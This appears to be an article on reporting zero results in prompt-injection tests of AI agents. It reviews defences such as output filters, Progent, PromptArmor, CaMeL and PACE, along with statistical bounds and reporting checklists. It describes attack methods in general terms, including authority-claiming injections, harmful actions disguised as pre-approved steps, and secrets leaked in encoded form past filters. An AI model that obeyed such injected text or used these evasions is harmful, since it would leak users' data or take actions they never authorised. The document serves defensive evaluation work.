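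To estimate the first probability, testers need a positive control, which is a system they know is vulnerable and which they attack in the same way. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their attacks on them succeed. The second probability is harder to estimate, because someone first has to find a system whose risk is acceptable.

The results on other models provide a positive control for the zeros against Argon. All three Flash attackers broke at least 83 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a fault in the attack program is unlikely to explain their failure against Argon. But Gemini 3.6 Flash is too easy a target to show how much the attackers differ. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 83 per cent of scenarios against another copy of itself and Argon broke 97 per cent, whereas against the harder Gemini 3.8 Flash they broke 24 and 66 per cent.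 A control is therefore most informative when it is nearly as hard to break as the system under test.

A positive control can also be used to compare defenders. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 27 per cent of scenarios when it attacked another copy of itself. If Argon were equally vulnerable, it would be practically impossible for the attacker to fail 100 times in a row. The zero is therefore very strong evidence that Argon resists this attacker better than Gemini 3.8 Flash does, though it is weak evidence of how Argon would fare against stronger attackers.

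An attack can pass a positive control on a small model and still be too weak for a larger one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested a guided search in which GPT-5 wrote the attack texts. The general-purpose texts succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time against Qwen3-4B and 4.7 per cent of the time against GPT-5. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, those rates fell to 10.7 and 0.4 per cent. A tester who had only GPT-5-mini as an attacker could have confirmed that the search worked on Qwen3-4B and then reported almost no successes against GPT-5.

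The kind of text that works also changes with the target. The search often succeeded against Qwen on the first attempt with a text that claimed authority over the agent. Such claims usually failed against GPT-5, where successful texts fitted in with the user's own task. A search tuned on a weak model may therefore concentrate on the wrong kind of attack for a stronger one.

Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce only one earlier open-source adaptive attack to compare with their own. It came from Prompt Siren, a testing framework from Meta's researchers. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, it broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. A version of their own attack, also using GLM-5.3, broke 6 of the 80 within 25 queries. The difference could be chance, and both rates are far below the 89 per cent that GLM-5.3 achieved against the same model on their own scenarios. The AgentDojo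 test had Gemini's safeguards outside the model switched on, different attacker goals and a smaller budget, so the low rates may have little to do with the model's own resistance.

Sometimes an optimiser's reward stays at zero and the search never makes progress. A zero success rate from such a run isn't evidence of robustness, because a faulty optimiser and a very strong defence would both produce it. Running the same optimiser against the undefended model would help distinguish the two. If it made progress there but not against the defended model, the defence would be the more likely reason for the zero.

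### An output filter and 15,000 failed attacks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero result from a much longer search. The researchers put three secrets, including a database access ID, in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had a language model, acting as the user, try to extract them. This is direct injection, so the results may not apply to hostile emails or web pages. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose testing tools the paper recommends.

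The attacker sent ten messages per round and developed the ones with the highest scores. Each leaked secret added 0.30 to a message's score, the chatbot's name added 0.10, and each run of at least seven consecutive words from the instructions added 0.05. Five defences, four based on prompts and one on screening the user's messages, eventually let through a reply that scored at least 0.9, the value of all three secrets. The first failed in round 39. The last, which repeated the security rules at the start and end of the prompt, failed in round 277. It had looked strong after 25 rounds, when its worst score was 0.05.

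The output filter never let through a leak that the scorer could detect. It is an ordinary program that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues attacked it in three runs, each with 500 rounds and 5,000 messages, and in three more runs of the same size with all the other defences added. They report 15,000 attacks, although the six runs add up to 30,000 messages.

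Neither total gives a valid bound. The attacker based its messages on earlier replies, so messages within a campaign were not independent, and the sample size is only six campaigns. That puts the upper bound on the share of campaigns that would succeed at 39 per cent. Even this figure assumes that the six campaigns are a random sample from a wider set, but they all used the same attacking and defending models.

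The filter's rule explains the zero better than the number of trials does. The filter and the scorer both look for text from the instructions, so the filter should block any reply that the scorer would count as a leak, whatever the attacker wrote. A reply that gave away a secret in a simple code or spelled it out letter by letter could pass the filter and still score zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded replies can evade both programs. An attacker that drew out such a reply would have received no reward for it, and so had no reason to develop that attack further. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the filter stops word-for-word leaks, but it can't show whether a secret got out in another form. Searching the recorded replies for encoded secrets would help answer that question.

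When Deep and colleagues removed the filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 messages leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, too low to include a secret. In this one campaign, the remaining defences apparently protected all three secrets for 500 rounds. The paper's claim is that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. This is true of the combined defence only if leaking the chatbot's name or a few words counts as breaking it.

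The filter's task is also unusually easy because the developer can list the three secrets in advance. An email assistant has to protect login codes that arrive after the developer has finished the software, and the user may have good reasons to ask for one. Whether forwarding a code is harmful depends on who receives it, which a list of forbidden strings doesn't take into account. The result supports checking for known secrets with an ordinary program, but it doesn't show that output filtering can stop an injected agent from taking harmful actions.

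### Progent and PromptArmor

Progent restricts an agent's actions by checking the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. An ordinary program does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading tool outputs, so an attacker might get it to allow a harmful call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tests this weakness on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. The experimenters work for LaunchSafe, which is basing its own security products on the same kind of defence, though it didn't build Progent.

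The evaluation used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, combined with all the attacker goals in that environment. The standard attack was AgentDojo's main template. The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template that presented the harmful action as a routine step with prior approval. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
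|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most of the standard attacks, but it also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The results for the adaptive attack are harder to interpret. Over the three runs, the percentages correspond to about 17 successes for the standard template and 13 for the adaptive one. The experimenters suspect that the disguise also made the text less persuasive to the agent. They didn't try the adaptive template on the undefended agent, so there is no positive control for it. If it worked in only 5 per cent of cases without a defence, a rate of 2.6 per cent would be weak evidence that Progent stops the attack. The three runs gave very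 similar results, but the experimenters had set the agent's randomness to zero and repeated the same cases, so the agreement shows mainly that the test is repeatable.

Other adaptive tests of Progent have also given low rates. Its developers report success rates of about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent for their own attacks on the model that updates the rules, and AutoDojo did no better against Progent than the fixed template did. The LaunchSafe experimenters still call their result one small data point, and say the next step is to try an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow.

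*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes the control that the Progent test lacks. The defence uses an ordinary language model to find injected instructions in the agent's input, then deletes them. With GPT-4.1, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 54.53 per cent to zero, even though a case counted as a successful attack if any of four templates worked.

For the adaptive test, Shi and colleagues used AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates and improves them according to how often they succeed. They ran it once against the undefended agent and once against the agent with PromptArmor. They then took the five best templates from each run and tried both sets on both versions of the agent.

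| Templates developed against | Success without PromptArmor | Success with PromptArmor | Injected inputs PromptArmor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 70.48% | 0.00% | 4.86% |
| Agent with PromptArmor | 36.99% | 0.34% | 2.26% |

If AgentVigil had learned to evade PromptArmor, PromptArmor should have missed its adapted texts more often than the others. It missed them less than half as often, and they were also only about half as successful against the undefended agent. AgentVigil probably had very few successes to learn from. Shi and colleagues conclude that PromptArmor is robust to this kind of adaptive attack, but judging by their figures, AgentVigil seems to have failed to adapt, so it is still unknown whether PromptArmor would resist a better attacker.

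PromptArmor relies on a language model's judgement, so its design does not rule out a text that deceives the model. When GPT-3.5 was used instead of GPT-4.1, attacks using the fixed templates succeeded 6.84 per cent of the time.

### What a design can rule out

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone. CaMeL is designed to limit the damage when an injection deceives the model. It fixes the sequence of actions from the user's request before outside text can influence the plan, which an ordinary program then carries out. The program labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels when the agent calls a tool.

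Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, so the plan has no step that sends mail. A stranger's email, however persuasive, can't change the plan to add one. This follows from how the program works rather than from a sample of attack texts, but it relies on several assumptions and covers only some kinds of harm. The table draws on the account of CaMeL in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

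| What the attacker tries to do | Does the design prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Add an action to the plan | Yes, if the user's request is trustworthy and the program works correctly |
| Supply a false detail, such as a payee, for a planned action | Only if the labels are correct and the rules forbid data from that source |
| Get the user to paste hostile text into the request | No, because CaMeL trusts the request |
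| Make a summary false or misleading | No, and its developers say that this is not one of their aims |
| Leak data indirectly, for example through whether an error occurs | Not fully, and its developers demonstrated two such leaks |

AutoDojo's zero success rate against CaMeL in 389 cases therefore adds little to the argument from design. It puts an upper bound of about 0.8 per cent on the true rate. That bound is too high for attacks that the design makes impossible, and it doesn't apply to indirect leaks, which are a different kind of attack. Further attempts to add actions to the plan would mainly check the program for bugs.

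Tests of such a defence are more useful when they target its assumptions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes attackers who try to falsify the labels on data, persuade users to approve harmful actions, and look for indirect leaks. It argues that researchers have not yet applied a standard, independent test of this kind to CaMeL and similar systems, and warns that confidence in earlier defences was also based on fixed benchmarks.

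With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee is hardest to apply when outside text has to determine what the agent does, for example when a user asks the assistant to read an email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but a user who approves many routine requests may stop reading them carefully and approve a harmful one.

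## How to report a zero result

If a paper reports that "the defence reduced attack success to 0 per cent", the test could have used five old templates or a month of work by experts, and the rest of the paper may not make clear which. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine documents showed how far the trials depended on one another.

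A report of a zero result is more useful if it includes the attacks tested, the numbers of successes and trials, what counted as one trial, and the upper bound on the attack success rate. Readers also need to know what information and resources the attacker had, and what the test left out.

### One sentence rewritten for three tests

For a fixed template set, take the developer with five templates and 120 scenarios again, with an invented result for the undefended agent:

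> With the defence in place, five published templates achieved the attacker's goal in 0 of 600 trials (each template once in each of 120 scenarios). Without it, they succeeded in 231 of 600. If the scenarios are independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which any of the five would work is 2.5 per cent. The templates are older than the defence, and nobody revised them after a failure. The test did not cover other texts, repeated attempts or an attacker who knows how the defence works.

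The bound uses 120 trials because the claim is about scenarios. The bound doesn't apply to other templates. An abstract can shorten this to "None of five fixed templates worked in 120 scenarios; we did not test adaptive attacks", which keeps the most important limits.

The second version, also with invented numbers, describes a replay of contest attacks:

> Testers tried 400 attacks from a 2025 contest once each against this model, in 40 scenarios, and none worked. Each attack had beaten at least one of ten earlier models, and 30 had beaten the most robust of them. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95 per cent upper bound is 7.2 per cent for the share of similar scenarios that such a set of old attacks would break. The contestants saw how the earlier models responded but never saw this one. The developer did not train the model on these attacks. Nobody has yet attacked this model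 directly in these scenarios.

Counting each replay as a trial would lower the bound to 0.7 per cent, but many of the saved attacks are near-copies of one another, so they are not independent trials. The number of saved attacks that had beaten the most robust model also matters. Attacks that work on weak models tend not to transfer to robust ones, as NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes, so a replay made up mostly of such attacks is an easy test.

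The third version describes a real experiment with an adaptive attacker. PACE is a defence that checks every tool call, just before it runs, against what the user's request authorises. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report in their abstract that a "reduced-scale adaptive search" succeeded on 0 of 30 targets. With details from their methods, the full version would be:

> An automated attacker with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 AgentDojo scenarios broke none of them with PACE in place and 21 without it. With PACE, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of similar scenarios the attacker would break is 9.5 per cent. The attacker used the same Qwen model as the agent. After each failure it could see the agent's tool calls and which of PACE's checks had blocked them. The test did not cover other models, the banking environment, larger budgets or scenarios in which the user's request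 already authorises the attacker's action.

Li and colleagues give a two-sided Wilson interval of 0 to 11.4 per cent. The exact one-sided upper bound is 9.5 per cent. Either is acceptable if the report names the method. Both count each campaign as one trial. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, follow the same rule in their own test framework and add that results with different budgets are not comparable.

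### What the PACE result covers

The search began with AgentDojo's fixed attack text and rewrote it. In the undefended run, the original text produced 12 of the 21 first successes and rewritten texts produced the other nine. The search therefore broke half of the 18 scenarios in which the fixed text had failed, which made it a stronger attacker than the template. It also continued to deceive the agent when PACE was on. The agent tried to make the attacker's tool call 157 times, and PACE blocked every one.

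The choice of scenarios limits the result more than their number does. Before the adaptive search, Li and colleagues checked all 629 AgentDojo scenarios and found 375 in which the attacker's action went beyond what the user's request authorised. They drew the 30 from this group. PACE is designed to refuse such actions, so the search mainly tested whether the program works as intended. The search tried none of the other 254 scenarios, in which the authorisation check would not stop the attacker's action. The abstract includes the restriction in the phrase "out-of-authority targets", but few readers will realise that it excludes 40 per cent of the benchmark.

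The search also used only the Qwen model, where none of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had already succeeded against PACE. On two other models with PACE, the most successful group of those attacks worked 5.1 and 8.1 per cent of the time, so the 0 of 30 is not PACE's worst result, even on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues report these less flattering figures because they don't pool benchmarks and their main table gives the worst group of attacks for each one. On gpt-5.6-luna with PACE, the worst-group rate was zero on two of the eight benchmarks and 30.8 per cent on InjecAgent's enhanced attacks. A simple average of the eight would be about 7 per cent, which describes none of them well. They also record the number of invalid runs and technical failures behind each rate. If a measure has no eligible cases, they enter "N/A" instead of zero so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a perfect score.

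### Choices that change the headline

The average success rate across several kinds of attack represents an attacker who picks one at random, while the rate for the most successful kind represents an attacker who already knows which works best. A report can also count a scenario as broken if any of the attacks works, which represents an attacker who tries them all. If two kinds of attack each break five of 100 scenarios, with no overlap, the average and the highest rate are both 5 per cent, but an attacker who tries both breaks 10 per cent.

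If no attack succeeds, the average and worst-case success rates are both zero. If even one succeeds, the average can still round to zero. The worst-case rate tends to be too high when it is the highest of several rates from small samples. A report can deal with both problems by giving the counts for each kind of attack.

The rate per attempt can mislead when the attacker stops attacking a scenario after its first success. Suppose it has up to 50 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and it breaks half of them on the first attempt and the rest never. It has broken half of the scenarios, but it succeeded in only 50 of 2,550 attempts, or about 2 per cent, because most of the attempts went into the scenarios it could not break. Dinu and Zeba therefore define a second rate that counts every scenario equally, however many attempts it received.

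If the attacker instead makes a fixed number of independent attempts, *n*, and *c* of them succeed, the tester can estimate the chance of at least one success within any smaller number, *k*. Dinu and Zeba use a standard formula:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. One success in ten attempts gives an estimate of 50 per cent for *k* = 5. The formula can't extend the result to more attempts than the tester made.

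Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts avoids having to choose one value of *k*. The tester records the attempt at which an attack first succeeded in each scenario, then plots the share of scenarios broken within each number of attempts. This usually needs no new runs, because the logs already contain the information. The curve also shows whether the success rate was still rising when the test ended.

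When no attack succeeds, the curve of success rate against number of attempts stays at zero, and its upper bound is also constant. In the PACE search, the upper bound is 9.5 per cent after both one attempt and 50, because it depends on the number of campaigns, and there are only 30. Allowing more attempts extends the claim to a more persistent attacker, but lowering the bound requires more scenarios.

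Testers should also decide in advance when the whole test will end. A developer who patches the defence after each successful attack and reports only the last clean run will eventually report zero. Kaur recommends publishing the sampling plan and decision criteria before the test. Li and colleagues fixed their sample, procedure and code before running even a five-scenario pilot.

### A checklist for prompt injection

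Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, filled in for each model and each category of harm. The table below adapts five of them to prompt injection and adds three that Kaur's template lacks, which are the number of attack templates, the scorer's miss rate and the usefulness retained.

| Item | What to report | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Successes, trials and excluded runs as whole numbers, with the upper bound | Cheap, from the logs |
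| Attempts per scenario | The number allowed, and whether the attacker stops at its first success | Cheap, from the logs |
| Distinct templates | How many there are and where they came from | Cheap |
| Correlation within templates | An estimate from the undefended run, or an assumed upper limit | Cheap once the undefended run exists |
| Undefended system | Successes with the same attacks, scenarios and budget | New run |
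| Usefulness retained | User tasks completed with and without the defence | New run, mostly without attacks |
| Scorer's miss rate | Known successes that the scorer failed to recognise | New check, partly by hand |
| Held-out attack families | Results for kinds of attack that played no part in building the defence | New experiment |

Kaur says laboratories already have all the data the template requires. That is true of the counts, but it seems optimistic about undefended controls and held-out attacks, at least for academic authors.

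Counts are ambiguous unless the report states what was counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, so the card gives the share of prompts that led to a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful. For correlated trials, Kaur recommends reporting two bounds, an exact one from the raw counts and another from a model of the correlation.

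The undefended run has to use the same cases as the defended one. Li and colleagues compared PACE's components on 1,167 selected cases. InjecAgent's enhanced attacks never worked in that subset, even with every component switched off, so those cases couldn't show which component helped. On the full benchmark, the same attacks succeeded up to 79 per cent of the time against the same undefended model. Using the full benchmark as the control would have made the defence appear responsible for the zeros in the subset.

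Usefulness can depend just as much on the choice of cases. PACE reduced usefulness by at most 2.9 percentage points on the full benchmarks, but on 60 selected AgentDyn cases the share of completed tasks fell from 66.7 to 33.3 per cent.

To check whether the scorer misses successful attacks, testers can create known successes without an attacker. They run the tool calls that achieve each goal, then vary them, for example by encoding the stolen data. If the scorer detects all 59 of 59 independent examples, the upper bound on its miss rate is just under 5 per cent. Li and colleagues checked by hand 20 of the 21 successes they recorded without a defence, but this could reveal only false alarms, not missed successes.

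Holding out whole families of attack is the most demanding item, because somebody has to find attacks unlike the ones the developers had in mind. Holding out tasks is easier. CAISI's red-teamers wrote their attacks using a random subset of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and measured success on the rest. The attacks also worked in the other three environments.

### What official guidance covers

Government guidance on reporting is more developed for fixed benchmarks than for attackers who adapt. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft standard of practice for automated benchmarks. Voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation should follow, according to the announcement. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluation bodies, excludes red-team testing, evaluations of agents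 and the interpretation of results, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the same network by ISED, a Canadian government department, has a wider scope. It recommends giving confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, reporting how far people checked automated scoring, and disclosing the evaluator's ties to the developer. It also says evaluators should state whether a result describes a single try or a user who rephrases the same request hundreds of times.

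The post's example is a model that scores 83 out of 100, with an interval of 74 to 89 per cent. That interval matches the Wilson formula, which gives 0 to 3.7 per cent for no successes in 100 attempts. The simpler textbook formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable for a zero count because it gives an interval from zero to zero, which looks like certainty.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* identifies another common fault in benchmark analyses, which can conflate different notions of performance. A zero success rate on five templates can likewise be mistaken for a result about templates in general, when it only covers those five.

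### When authors cannot afford a full adaptive test

A small adaptive test can take fewer agent runs than the static experiments that authors already do, although many authors object that a full adaptive test costs too much. He and colleagues cut their adaptive test to 40 cases for this reason, and an attacker with hundreds of queries in each of 629 scenarios would be beyond most university budgets. The PACE search, by contrast, needed at most 1,500 agent runs with the defence and 1,500 without it, plus the model calls that wrote the new texts. The comparison of PACE's components, which used fixed attacks, contains 9,336 scored runs. The undefended half of an adaptive test also needs fewer runs than its limit, because each campaign stops at the first success.

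A minimal credible test might use about 30 scenarios chosen at random, 50 attempts at each, and an attacker that knows how the defence works. It would run the same search on the undefended system and report both results as counts. If the search can break 10 per cent of scenarios, 30 independent searches have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one success. A test of this size can expose defences that fail badly, as most of those tested by Nasr and colleagues did, but claiming a rate below 1 per cent would take 299 scenarios without a success.

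Fifty attempts may be too few against some defences. On GPT-5 Mini with MELON, half of the successful searches needed 110 queries or more. Authors limited to a fixed number of runs must therefore choose between testing more scenarios and making more attempts at each. For a first test of a new defence, making more attempts at fewer scenarios seems better, because a single working attack would show that the defence can be broken.

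Authors who lack the computing power for an automated search can attack their own defence by hand for a day or two, and report how long they spent and how many texts they tried. If they don't do that, the abstract should say that the attacks were fixed. Saying so would have prevented the most likely misreading of RAISED's 1.0 per cent.

### Reporting without publishing the attacks

Some developers also object that publishing attacks gives attackers ready-made tools. The risk is real, but the checklist doesn't require the text of any attack. A report can give the number of attack texts, their origin, the kind of deception they use (such as a claim of authority or a disguise as ordinary data) and the number that worked without the defence. ISED likewise recommends withholding the contents of a sensitive dataset but describing how the evaluators built and validated it, possibly with synthetic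 examples.

The objection is also weaker for a zero result than for a successful attack. None of the texts worked against the defended system, so publishing them would reveal little about how to break it. They could still harm other systems, because the PACE attacker broke 21 of 30 scenarios on the undefended agent and many real agents have no special defence. The software released by Li and colleagues replaces harmful payloads with harmless stand-ins, so readers can examine the test without receiving a working attack.

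Withholding texts also helps keep them out of later models' training data. ISED suggests keeping back a large proportion of a test set for this reason, and having impartial bodies hold it.

When testers keep their attacks secret, other researchers can't repeat the test or look for mistakes in it. ISED's solution is to give the public the results and a general description, while government institutes and the developers of the affected system can receive the attacks themselves. The Gray Swan contest partly follows this approach, since NIST reports that CAISI will receive data from it, including the participants' attack strategies. A tester who withholds the attacks can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, so that an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has changed it.

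### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

The sentences below assume a scorer that recognises successful attacks, and counts that allow a reader to calculate the bound.

| Evidence for the zero | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| A percentage without counts | The developer reports a rate that rounds to zero. |
| Fixed templates, no undefended run | These texts did not work on this system, for reasons unknown. |
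| Fixed templates that work without the defence | The defence stops these texts in nearly all similar scenarios, up to the stated bound. |
| Replay of contest attacks kept out of training | The system resists most attacks of the kind that beat earlier models. |
| Adaptive attacker that was never shown to work | This attacker found nothing, and may have been too weak to find anything. |
| Adaptive attacker that breaks the undefended system | An attacker with this method, knowledge and budget would break at most the stated share of similar scenarios. |
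| People attacking the system directly | This group, with this many attempts, found no working attack in these scenarios. |
| A design that blocks the action, plus tests of the program | The attacker cannot cause this action while the listed assumptions hold. |
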